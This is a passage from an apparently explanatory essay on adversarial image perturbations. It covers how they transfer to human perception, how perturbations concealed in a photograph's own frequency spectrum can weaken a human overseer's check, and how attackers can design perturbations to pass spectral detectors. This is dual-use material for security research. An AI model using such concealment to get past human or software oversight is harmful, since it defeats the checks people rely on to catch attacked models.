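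The effect on people is therefore real but small, and a human overseer with enough time is still a much better check on an attacked model than a second network. In Elsayed and colleagues' tests, the large perturbations had a success rate of 57 to 89 per cent in fooling networks that were not used to make them.

However, frequency matching could weaken that check. Elsayed and colleagues altered a picture of a cat to look more like a dog, and the result looked less like a dog to them when they left out the eye-like blur. That is an informal observation about one picture, and Veerabadran and colleagues provide better evidence. They made perturbations with a convolutional network and a self-attention network (the kind used in vision transformers), then asked 396 people which altered picture looked more like the target. People tended to choose the picture from the self-attention network, which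 had a stronger shape bias (46.9 per cent against 41.7) and produced perturbations that followed the edges of objects more closely. The two networks also differed in design, so neither shape bias nor frequency use is clearly the cause. Still, both results suggest that an attack on a more human-like model is more likely to look meaningful to a person.

### Perturbations that follow a picture's own spectrum

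On a plain background, people are most sensitive to coarse patterns, but photographs usually have strong low-frequency contrast, which masks other patterns of similar frequency. A model matched to human vision therefore pushes an attacker towards frequencies that people see well on a plain background but that the photograph can hide. In the two-band example, if the photograph reduced people's sensitivity in the low band from 4 to 1, the retrained model would again be exactly as weak as the original, even when the two are compared at equal visibility.

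An attacker can use this by putting most of the perturbation where the picture already has strong contrast. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) describes an attack that takes its starting pattern from the unaltered picture's spectrum and can also confine the changes to low frequencies. The attack is designed to find a working perturbation in fewer tries, and any concealment is a side effect.

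Programs that protect artists' pictures from image generators provide a closer example. According to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025), the changes made by two of them, Glaze and Nightshade, follow the directions in which the picture's own frequencies are strongest. The paper says this is why the changes are hard for people to see but software can consistently detect them. *BlurGuard* (2025) says that many perturbations used to protect pictures from AI editing are too small for people to see but give the picture a spectrum unlike that of a natural photograph.

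Software could therefore look for perturbations that an overseer would miss. But Yin and colleagues warn that the statistics of perturbations depend on how the attacker makes them, and that many earlier claims of a reliable detector were false for this reason. An attacker who knows that a program checks the spectrum can design the perturbation to pass that check too.
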